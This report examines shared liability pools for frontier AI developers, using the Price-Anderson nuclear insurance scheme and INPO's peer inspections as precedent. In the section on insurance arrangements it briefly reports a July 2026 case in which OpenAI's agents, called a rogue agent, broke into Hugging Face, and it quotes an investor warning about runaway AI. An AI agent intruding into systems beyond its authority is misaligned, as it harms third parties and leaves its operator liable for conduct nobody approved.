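# Shared liability pools and mutual self-regulation among frontier AI developers

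## What is a liability pool, and why is one proposed for AI developers?

In a liability pool, the members of a group share the cost of harm that any one of them causes to outsiders. Owners of American nuclear reactors have belonged to one since 1975 under the Price-Anderson Act. Several writers have proposed something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They argue that a firm can cause far more damage than it can pay for.

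Suppose one developer's model causes $100 billion of harm. Victims sue under tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation, and the courts find the developer liable, or legally required to pay, for the full amount. If the developer can pay only $20 billion, the victims collect that much and the developer goes bankrupt. The victims bear the other $80 billion, except for what their own insurance or public relief covers. Shareholders lose only what they invested.

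Under a pool, the other developers would pay the residual liability, which is the $80 billion in damages that the responsible firm cannot pay. If the pool had five members of equal size, the four not involved in the accident would each owe $20 billion. This kind of charge, paid after a loss, is called an assessment.

A liability pool clearly leaves victims better off, but it is harder to say whether it makes an accident less likely. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it is liable for, as when a haulage company with one lorry and no savings causes a crash that kills ten people. Such a firm has too little financial reason to prevent accidents. If a catastrophe has a yearly chance p and causes harm H, and the firm can pay at most W, the firm expects to pay p × min(H, W) a year, while society expects to lose p × H. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100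 billion of harm, the developer can pay at most $20 billion, and a safety measure would cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The measure saves society an expected $500 million a year but saves the developer only $100 million. If it costs $300 million a year, a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. Real developers also have other reasons to take care, such as reputation, regulators and the consciences of their staff, so the example shows a tendency and doesn't predict what any developer will do.

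With a pool, each of the other four members also saves $100 million a year from the measure, so the five together save the full $500 million and should want it as a group. But the developer that would have to carry out the measure still saves only $100 million, so its own costs and benefits are unchanged. Any improvement has to come from pressure by the other four, who now have a reason to apply it. Most of the debate over pools is about whether they would do so and whether they could.

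A badly designed pool can make developers less careful. Suppose the five members split every loss equally from the first dollar. A developer that caused $20 billion of harm, which it could have paid for alone, would then pay only $4 billion. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, as when a tenant with generous contents insurance stops locking the windows. A pool can limit moral hazard by taking everything the responsible firm has before charging the other members, as in the $100 billion example.

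### Pools, policies, captives and backstops

A liability pool covers only third-party harm, which is harm the policyholder does to others. A shopkeeper's third-party cover, for example, compensates a customer who slipped on the shop floor. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding the shop after a fire. A single AI incident can involve both. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, discusses the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A victim in that position may be able to recover its data-restoration costs and lost business under its own cyber policy. The operator of the rogue agent is in a weaker position, because its cyber policy will not automatically pay for an attack on somebody else, and its errors-and-omissions policy (cover for professional mistakes) generally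 requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator.

Under a commercial policy, a firm pays a fixed premium in advance, and an outside insurer promises to pay claims up to a limit. In a mutual insurer, the policyholders own the company. Shipowners, for example, jointly own clubs that insure them against spills and collisions. Like an ordinary insurer, a mutual may still collect premiums in advance and build reserves.

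A pool can operate without reserves if it relies on retrospective premiums, which members owe only if a loss occurs. In the example above, each innocent developer pays nothing in a year without a catastrophe and $20 billion after one. This keeps capital free for other uses, but the money may not be available when it is needed.

A captive is an insurer owned by the single firm it insures, such as a subsidiary that an oil company sets up to cover its own refineries. Its reserves are the parent's own money, though it may buy some reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from outside. Under a government backstop, taxpayers cover losses above some threshold, roughly as in the federal terrorism insurance programme in the United States. Writers on AI sometimes use "Price-Anderson-style" for a backstop and sometimes for a pool, although the two differ in who pays.

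Here is how the $100 billion divides under each arrangement. The commercial policy covers up to $300 million, and the developer can pay $20 billion of its own in every case.

| Arrangement | Responsible developer | Other four developers | Outside insurer | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tort law alone | $20bn | 0 | 0 | 0 | $80bn |
| Commercial policy | $20bn | 0 | $0.3bn | 0 | $79.7bn |
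| Captive, no reinsurance | $20bn | 0 | 0 | 0 | $80bn |
| Liability pool | $20bn | $80bn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government backstop | $20bn | 0 | 0 | $80bn | 0 |

The arrangements also differ in who gains a reason to monitor the developer. An outside insurer has a reason to do so, but only for losses up to its policy limit. Under a backstop, the government has a reason, though it might not act like a creditor. Only the pool gives a reason to competitors, who know the most about how to build such a system and what can go wrong with it.

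### How much cover a developer can buy

The $300 million in the table is roughly OpenAI's insurance cover for emerging AI risks, according to unnamed people cited in a Financial Times report of October 2025. OpenAI was then considering a form of self-insurance, which rests on the same principle as a captive, out of roughly $60 billion of investor funds. The $300 million figure is more than a year old and comes second-hand from The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper, still used it in September 2026.

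Policies written specifically for AI are smaller. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting from October 2026. CSIS puts the ceiling for specialty products generally at $25–50 million per insured. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that nobody sells that much. One might discount his view of demand because he sells AI insurance, but his account of supply fits the other figures.

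$300 million is less than 0.4% of the $80 billion shortfall in the example. It is also a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full settlement.

Insurers have been excluding AI risks from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which supplies standard policy forms to much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to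 a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

These figures overstate the retreat so far. A filing gives an insurer the right to exclude AI risk, but Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of exclusions as limited. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is in policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers in October to oppose exclusions and said it would steer clients elsewhere. Some new coverage is also being introduced. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the insurer Cowbell will sell a standalone policy to small and medium-sized businesses from January 2027, covering first-party losses and third-party claims when an AI agent exceeds its authority.

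The exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, so they don't directly measure what insurance a frontier developer can buy. They probably affect developers indirectly, because a customer that cannot insure its use of a model has good reason to ask the model's developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses. Sellers notes that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no cap. Other contracts may do the opposite. CSIS describes AI vendors capping their liability, which leaves the risk with business customers and, in turn, consumers.

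Anthropic warned investors about insurance for a catastrophic AI incident in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on October 26 as part of its application to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity or the expertise to cover harm on that scale. Anthropic also called the market for AI-specific cover "nascent and evolving", as quoted by the National Law Review, and said it might be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have reason to list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits, but this warning is consistent with what insurers report.

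The $20 billion estimate of what a developer could pay looks low for the richest firms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing about $131 billion on hand, so a $100 billion judgment in late 2026 would take about three-quarters of Anthropic's money and might not bankrupt it at once. He also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Money set aside for data centres will not be available to compensate victims a few years later, and smaller developers never had it. The $20 billion figure therefore best represents a rich developer that has since spent its money, or a smaller one. Bloomberg Law observes that insurance may be largely irrelevant to harm on a civilisational scale. A pool is meant for losses that are larger than insurers will cover but that an economy can survive.

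The private market might yet fill more of this gap. Cyber insurance went through a similar cycle. Existing policies at first covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then insurers excluded those losses, and then a dedicated market developed, which CSIS estimates took about 20 years to mature. Raising limits from $50 million to tens of billions would require growth of several hundredfold, and capital is not the only obstacle. Insurers cannot see which models a client runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist, and CSIS considers this the most basic reason they cannot price the risk. They also fear losses that hit many clients at once. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling, who thinks insurers can handle operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but finds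 system-wide failures and extreme scenarios with little history much harder to insure.

Even a small policy can bring some scrutiny, since underwriters often run simulation tests on a model before they cover it. But an insurer with $50 million at stake will spend only as much on scrutiny as that amount justifies.

### Two predictions

Advocates of a pool expect it to make developers monitor one another. Developers already bear some of the harm from each other's accidents. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring reputational damage, public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry. A pool would turn part of this shared risk into a specific financial obligation. A developer that might owe $20 billion for a rival's mistake would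 want to know how the rival tests its models and, unlike most insurers, employs people who could understand the answer.

Sceptics expect free-riding, which means benefiting from others' care or monitoring without paying for one's own. In the example of the five developers, suppose that a proper inspection of the risky one costs $150 million a year and leads it to adopt the safety measure. The other four would save $400 million in total but only $100 million each, so none would pay for the inspection alone and each would hope that another did. Sceptics also expect collusion, because rivals who meet to settle safety terms can use the same meetings to agree on prices, set conditions that a newcomer cannot meet, or agree to go easy on each other's inspections.

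Both predictions start from the same incentives. For the hopeful one to come true in this example, the four developers would need a way to split the inspection bill and a penalty that costs the risky developer more than the $200 million a year it gains by skipping the measure.

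## How do reactor owners pay for one another's accidents?

American reactor owners pay for harm to the public in two layers. Owners buy an insurance policy for each plant site, and if an accident does more harm than the policy covers, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess. Congress created the first layer with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and added the second by amendment in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires owners to join this pool as a condition of their licence.

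### The policy and the shared charge

The first layer is a $500 million liability policy for each site, regardless of how many reactors it has. Owners of large reactors must buy as much private insurance as the market offers on reasonable terms, so the requirement rises as more coverage becomes available. The latest increase, from $450 million, came in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

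American Nuclear Insurers, a group of American insurers and reinsurers that share the risk, issues all these policies. It is separate from the pool of reactor owners in the second layer. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, or 0.22% of the cover. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States all exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them. Insurers are now adding AI exclusions, but no similar scheme covers the excluded losses.

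Victims can bring their claims to the reactor's owner without working out which company was at fault, and the same cover protects designers, suppliers and anyone else who is liable. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. A claimant then has to show that the radioactive material caused an injury or property damage, and how large the loss was.

Once damages pass $500 million, the owners owe retrospective premiums, which split the excess equally among all reactors with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts of electricity. eCFR's *Subpart B*, the online text of the NRC's rules, caps the premium at $158,026,000 per reactor per accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in a calendar year. For the 95 reactors the NRC counts in the pool, this second layer comes to $15.0 billion, and the site's own policy brings the total to $15.5 billion. The owners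 keep the second-layer money until an accident happens, although the NRC describes it as a fund that contains about $15 billion.

The size of the pool therefore depends on how many reactors belong to it. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. At today's maximum, each departure removes $158 million from the second layer. The NRC has let owners of some closed reactors leave, including the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1, according to the Federal Register's *Exelon Generation Company, LLC; TMI-2 Solutions, LLC; Three Mile Island Nuclear Station* (2021). To match the $15 billion that reactor owners can raise, five AI developers would each have to contribute $3 billion.

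In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The NRC had asked for only 10 years, mainly because companies were beginning to deploy new reactor designs, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). The expiry date affects only reactors licensed after it, since those licensed earlier keep their cover for as long as they operate.

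### What the 1975 amendment replaced

Before 1975, taxpayers bore the risk that the other reactor owners bear now. Under the 1957 Act, an owner bought $60 million of private insurance, the most the market then offered, and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million. The owner's liability was capped at the total, $560 million. This government backstop, of the kind described earlier, covered almost 90% of the maximum. Power companies and equipment suppliers had told Congress that they would probably stay out of the nuclear business without a limit on liability.

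Congress expected from the start that the government would eventually withdraw. *Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2021) includes the final draft of an NRC report to Congress that traces how it did so. In 1965 Congress decided that promised federal cover would shrink by a dollar for every dollar that private cover rose above $60 million. But private cover grew slowly and had reached only $125 million by 1975. That year Congress amended the law to make owners liable for up to $5 million per large reactor after an accident anywhere in the industry.

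At first the amendment gave victims no extra money, since the total stayed at $560 million. It moved part of the bill from taxpayers to the industry, and the industry's part grew with every new reactor. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Private insurance by then covered $160 million, and charges of $5 million on each of the 80 reactors would cover the other $400 million, so the federal government no longer had to promise any money for accidents at large reactors.

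Victims gained much more in 1988, when Congress raised the maximum charge from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. The figure was a compromise between compensating victims and limiting the burden on utilities. Congress noted that it was less than a third of the premiums that a utility pays, on average, over a reactor's 40-year life. The 1988 law also tied the maximum to inflation, and adjustments since then, including one that Congress made in 2005, have raised it to $158 million.

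### A $5 billion accident

If an accident at a single-reactor site caused $5 billion of harm to the public, American Nuclear Insurers would pay the first $500 million under the site's policy. The remaining $4.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, comes to $47.4 million each.

Owners can owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so they pay in two instalments. They owe $24.7 million per reactor in the first year, which raises $2.35 billion, and $22.7 million per reactor in the second, which raises the remaining $2.15 billion. A company with 20 reactors owes $947 million in all. Because the claims would use up more than 15% of the available money, a federal court would also have to approve a plan for deciding which claims to pay first.

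The same method gives the results below for other sizes of accident. The figures leave out legal costs.

| Harm to the public | Site's policy pays | Each reactor owes | Calendar years of payments | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4bn | $0.4bn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5bn | $0.5bn | $47.4m | 2 | 0 |
| $15bn | $0.5bn | $152.6m | 7 | 0 |
| $50bn | $0.5bn | $165.9m | 7 | $33.7bn |

In the last row, owners owe more than $158 million per reactor because the NRC can add a surcharge of up to 5% when claims exceed both layers.

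### Equal shares for safe and unsafe reactors

An owner's share is its number of covered reactors divided by the number in the pool, regardless of how well it runs them. A plant with a spotless record owes the same $47.4 million as one that the NRC has repeatedly fined. So does San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer operates but still belongs to the pool. American Nuclear Insurers rates individual plants when it sets premiums for the first layer (discussed in a later section), but the second layer doesn't use such ratings.

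The owner of the reactor that had the accident also pays $47.4 million for that reactor and no more. In the pool in the previous section, the responsible firm paid everything it could before the others paid anything. Price-Anderson protects the rest of the responsible owner's assets by limiting total liability for an accident to the two layers plus the surcharge. In this example, an owner with one reactor bears less than one cent of each dollar of harm it does to the public. An owner with 20 reactors bears about 19 cents, so larger companies have a stronger incentive to prevent accidents.

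On its own, that would tend to create moral hazard. But reactor owners have other reasons to avoid accidents, and the largest may be the damage to their own property. The cleanup after the Three Mile Island accident cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal expenses. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for on-site costs, which reduces their losses, but an owner can still lose a reactor that it expected to run for decades. An AI developer might not face an equivalent loss, since a model can do great harm to other people without damaging its developer's data centres.

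### What secures payment

The NRC asks owners every year for evidence that they could pay, to guard against the risk that they will have spent the money by the time of an accident. An owner can provide a surety bond, a letter of credit, a revolving loan or government securities held in escrow. It can also submit a certified financial statement showing that it could raise the money within three months from cash flow, reserves or both. The statement costs almost nothing, but it is weaker security than a bond because an owner's finances can worsen after it files the statement.

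If an owner fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and then recover the money, with a lien (a legal claim) on everything the owner has. If the NRC finds that the owner could afford to repay but hasn't done so after 120 days, it moves to suspend the owner's licence for 30 days and can then terminate it, both serious threats to a company that makes its money by running a reactor.

The private insurers guarantee much less. They bill the owners and hold the policy for the second layer, but eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I* limits their payments under it to the premiums they collect, plus any contingent liability they have accepted. The government therefore bears most of the risk that owners default.

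The government can also advance money when claims come due before the owners' payments. In the $5 billion example, the first year's charges and the site's policy together supply $2.85 billion. If valid claims that year came to $4 billion, the NRC would have to ask Congress for the missing $1.15 billion, or borrow it from the Treasury if Congress had already approved such borrowing. Later premiums would repay the advance with interest. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, the NRC can also postpone part of the yearly charge for an owner of several reactors if paying in full would cause undue hardship. That owner pays the difference later, with interest.

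So the second layer is a private pool backed by a public lender. The yearly cap and the right to postpone payment exist because a sudden charge could damage the companies that owe it, a danger that a later section examines for AI developers. The drawback is that victims may have to wait for Congress to act.

### Above the limit

The owners' liability ends at about $16.3 billion, even if claims exceed both layers and the surcharge. If a court finds that claims from an accident may exceed that limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggested sources of money and at least one compensation plan. Congress has committed to take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation", but has set aside no money for it. Under the statute, Congress can still tax the reactor owners to raise the money.

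The limit could matter in a severe accident. For the draft report attached by Hanson, the NRC collected owners' estimates of the off-site economic damage from the worst accident they had modelled. The estimates ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, depending on the plant. The two layers would easily cover the lowest estimate but less than a third of the highest. According to the same draft, damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan exceeded $200 billion.

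Fukushima involved three reactors at once, and the American charges apply separately to each nuclear incident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the liability limit for a comparable American accident at $47.8 billion, because owners would owe the full charge three times for every reactor in the pool. They would owe nearly $500 million per reactor, though the yearly cap would spread the payments over time.

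Critics regard the limit on liability as a subsidy, since owners avoid part of the cost of the worst accidents and so spend less on insurance. Supporters reply that the pool gives victims money they might not get, or might wait longer for, in an ordinary lawsuit. Both can be right, because the pool's value to victims depends on the size of the accident. It probably gives victims of a $5 billion accident a better chance of being paid than suing a single utility would, but it would leave about two-thirds of the harm from a $50 billion accident for Congress to address.

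### Three Mile Island

The largest test of the Act came on March 28, 1979, when the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The first layer then held $140 million. (The draft attached by Hanson gives $160 million, but that limit comes from a rule published nine days after the accident.)

Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last of the litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

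Insurers paid about $71 million, including $42 million to claimants and $29 million for expenses such as legal costs. That was roughly half of the first layer, so other reactor owners paid nothing through the second. The Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that no accident had exceeded the first layer. From 1957 to 2018, the insurers paid about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents of every kind, slightly more than a single site's policy covers today.

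The record is therefore good evidence that insurers can pay modest claims quickly, but it includes no direct evidence about whether reactor owners would pay a large assessment. There has never been a real call on the second layer, so the liens, licence suspensions and Treasury advances are untested.

Membership also has a low expected cost because large accidents are rare. The draft attached by Hanson puts the probability of an accident that damages a reactor's core at 0.05 over 10 years, or about 0.5% a year, apparently for the whole American industry. Even if every such accident used up the entire second layer, which Three Mile Island did not come close to doing, the expected charge would be about $790,000 per reactor per year, less than the $1.1 million that a single-reactor site pays for its own policy. Across all 95 reactors, that comes to $75 million a year, so the owners as a group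 could justify spending a good deal on checking one another's plants. But an owner with one reactor would save less than $1 million a year even if the checks prevented every accident. The owners nevertheless founded an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in the same year as the Three Mile Island accident.

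## Did shared liability lead reactor owners to inspect one another?

Reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 and have inspected one another's plants through it ever since. Some advocates of liability pools credit the Price-Anderson Act for these inspections. The blogger aashishreddy, for example, argues that INPO emerged partly because owners realised that another company's negligence could leave them with a bill, but cites no source. The dates don't support this explanation well. Owners had been exposed to retrospective premiums for about 20 months before the Three Mile Island accident without inspecting one another. They started within a year of the accident, which cost them nothing in premiums.

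### The warning from Davis-Besse

Congress ordered the premiums in 1975, but the NRC's rules for them did not take effect until August 1, 1977. From then on, each owner had a financial reason to care whether the others learned from their mistakes.

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and closed a backup valve in the same line. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to send new instructions to its other customers, but it had not done so by March 1979.

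Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was also a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators made the same mistake. This time the reactor was close to full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. By then the core was badly overheated.

The owners' shared liability had given them a reason to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse, but the industry had no organisation of its own responsible for doing so. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1979 the commission called for stricter federal standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which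 in 2011 considered INPO as a model for offshore drillers.

In 1980 the owners also founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer. At first it covered the cost of replacement electricity when an accident shut a member's plant, and it later added property damage and decontamination.

### Why the owners acted

Trout (2025) uses this history in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* to argue that charges owed only after a loss may be too weak to make an industry police itself. He points out that reactor owners did not create a mutual insurer or an effective self-regulatory body until they had experienced Three Mile Island and started paying premiums in advance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so he has a professional interest in advance premiums.

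He is right that shared liability had produced no peer inspection by the time of the accident, although it had been in force for only about 20 months. But the accident did not produce the industry's first mutual, because some utilities had already formed Nuclear Mutual Limited to cover property damage in the early 1970s. Advance premiums can't explain INPO's founding, because the owners set up INPO before NEIL.

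That doesn't prove the premiums had no influence. The accident may have made a future charge seem much more likely, even though the insurers' $71 million in payments stayed within the first layer. But the premiums were too small to be a strong motive. At the previous section's estimate of a 0.5% yearly chance of core damage somewhere in the industry, a maximum charge of $5 million would cost each reactor an expected $25,000 a year. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then operating. Adjusting for inflation and a higher accident risk in 1979 would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

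Owners stood to lose far more from a government shutdown of their plants than from the shared liability charge. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had owners of other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut them for modifications, and it stopped issuing new operating licences for nearly a year. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, put the wholesale price of electricity at $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour and a nuclear plant's variable cost at about $15. At $50, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $840,000 a day above its variable costs. The maximum charge in 1979 was $5 million, or roughly $15 million in 2011 dollars, which such a reactor would earn in less than three weeks.

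Owners also shared a reputation. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other nuclear chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The title of the main history of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, echoes his remark. Taylor and Wolak explain that nuclear companies depended on one another's reputations more than banks do. The public could turn against every reactor after one accident because electricity companies can burn coal or gas instead, whereas an economy can't do without banks.

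Reputational and regulatory pressure are hard to separate, because public fear leads politicians to close plants. Trout cites work by Rees and Neil Gunningham arguing that a lasting threat of tighter regulation is crucial to sustaining self-regulation. These two pressures explain the timing of INPO's founding much better than the premiums do, because both were weak before March 1979 and intense afterwards, while the maximum premium stayed at $5 million.

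### What NEIL added

NEIL helps explain why reactor owners stay in INPO, though not why they founded it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, writes that NEIL requires its members to join INPO. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes a slightly looser rule, under which a member that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight. No member had ever tried, and the commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

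NEIL also wanted to see INPO's findings. By November 1984 it had required Philadelphia Electric, a member, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors. By 2011 access was more restricted. NEIL could read the ratings at INPO's office at least once a year but received no copies. NEIL charged lower premiums to plants with top ratings, which a later section examines.

NEIL partly supports the case for a pool. Its members own it and pay for one another's losses, and within about four years of its founding it was asking for inspection reports. But it covers first-party losses, such as a wrecked turbine or months of lost output. Harm to a reactor's neighbours falls under Price-Anderson, whose second layer has no comparable membership rule. The nuclear record therefore includes a mutual insurer for members' own losses that reinforced peer inspection, but no third-party pool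 that created such inspection.

The two arrangements differ in other ways that might matter more than the type of loss. NEIL collects premiums every year and has a board and staff who can ask for reports. The second layer collects nothing until an accident, and its members have no collective body for supervising each other. NEIL can also levy extra charges after large losses, so the difference in timing is only partial.

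Private insurers were already covering liability to the public before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout concludes that mutuals may handle collective problems better than insurers with outside shareholders, though he concedes that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without those insurers. One accident is weak evidence that one type of insurer generally does better than another.

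### How INPO evaluates a plant

In 2011, 26 utilities operated reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes teams of about 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for a single evaluation and could not come from the utility under inspection.

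An evaluation took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent, two weeks at the plant, and the rest writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president. On site, inspectors examined maintenance, engineering, training and how managers dealt with known problems. They watched operators in a simulator and, where possible, observed the plant starting up or shutting down. They didn't use a checklist, because INPO thought one would encourage staff to tick boxes.

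INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Full reports went only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, but once a year INPO's president showed all the chief executives every site's grade at a private meeting. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain the grade there, and others might offer to lend him staff. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants that had earned a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award.

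One chief executive described the meeting to Rees as "management by embarrassment". In his account, heads of the best plants were proud, those whose plants were rated 3 sat passively, and those whose plants were rated 4 or 5 felt uneasy while the group discussed their problems. He attributed the effect to egotism, because people who had worked their way up to running a utility did not want their peers to see them as poor performers.

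INPO's reports were once less candid. It first sent them to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees found dozens of these early reports carefully worded and tactful. Chief executives worried about the risks of written criticism, and INPO's staff softened their criticism to suit them. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said this made discussions of problems more open. He had reason to defend his organisation's practice, but Rees's reading of the early reports supports him.

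These arrangements solve the two problems that the five developers in the first section faced. Each utility pays towards INPO's budget according to how many reactors it owns, so none is tempted to leave the cost of inspections to others. A utility that ignores an inspection faces embarrassment, higher insurance costs and, if INPO alerts the regulator, federal intervention.

INPO also pays salaries that match the industry's, which avoids a weakness of many government inspectorates. But its independence has limits. Its founders considered appointing directors from outside the nuclear industry. According to Taylor and Wolak, others argued that owners would not accept such a board's authority, and the seats went to utility executives.

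### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on one case, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the case in a January 1988 letter to a special committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month (Austin 1988).

According to Pate, INPO's evaluators found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and warned the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. In April 1986 Pate met the company's top two executives about an error with the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction, because he was concerned that the company had not trained its operators on similar errors at other plants. INPO was trying to prevent this kind of failure, which had allowed Three Mile Island to repeat an earlier incident at Davis-Besse, but Peach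 Bottom's managers were slow to respond. In October the plant's rating improved slightly, to a 4.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company running the plant had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to managers, without success. Staff told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

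At the company's request, INPO assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. It argued that the problems lay mainly at the plant, while INPO and the panel blamed head office. When INPO asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation, the company at first refused. In September 1987 INPO again rated the plant 5.

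Pate wrote to the board that plant staff had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at head office had been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to the NRC, to NEIL and to the other utilities that owned shares in the plant. The board then pushed the top managers into what Taylor and Wolak, drawing on Rees, call "early retirement".

In his 2025 article, Trout cites Rees to say that INPO orchestrated the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the NRC. "Leaking" is probably the wrong word. Taylor and Wolak, summarizing Rees, write that the industry panel's harsh criticism moved the board, and they don't mention a leak. Pate openly asked for the NRC to receive his letter, and the company sent it. Trout's 2024 account, that INPO shared its unheeded warnings with the board and the NRC, is closer to the documents.

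The oil spill commission also made two errors in its account. It said that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's shutdown order, but Pate himself attributed the order to the reports of sleeping operators. It also said that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom received a 5 after the December 1985 evaluation and ran for more than a year before the NRC closed it.

Peach Bottom is good evidence that peers can diagnose a badly run plant, since INPO identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown. It is weaker evidence that peers can correct one, because the executives lost their jobs only after a federal order had closed the plant and the company had lost months of output. The case also offers little support for retrospective premiums. INPO's best-known intervention came when the maximum charge was still $5 million, and Congress did not raise it until later in 1988.

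### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. A plant's capacity factor is its output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year. According to Taylor and Wolak, the average for American reactors rose from less than 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. They treat capacity factor as a good measure of how well a plant operates, because nuclear plants are cheap to run and owners rarely switch them off by choice.

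In a 1996 econometric study, Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the chance that a running plant would shut down unexpectedly, given how long it had been running. That chance was falling before Three Mile Island and fell faster afterwards. Plants that had been most prone to unplanned shutdowns improved most.

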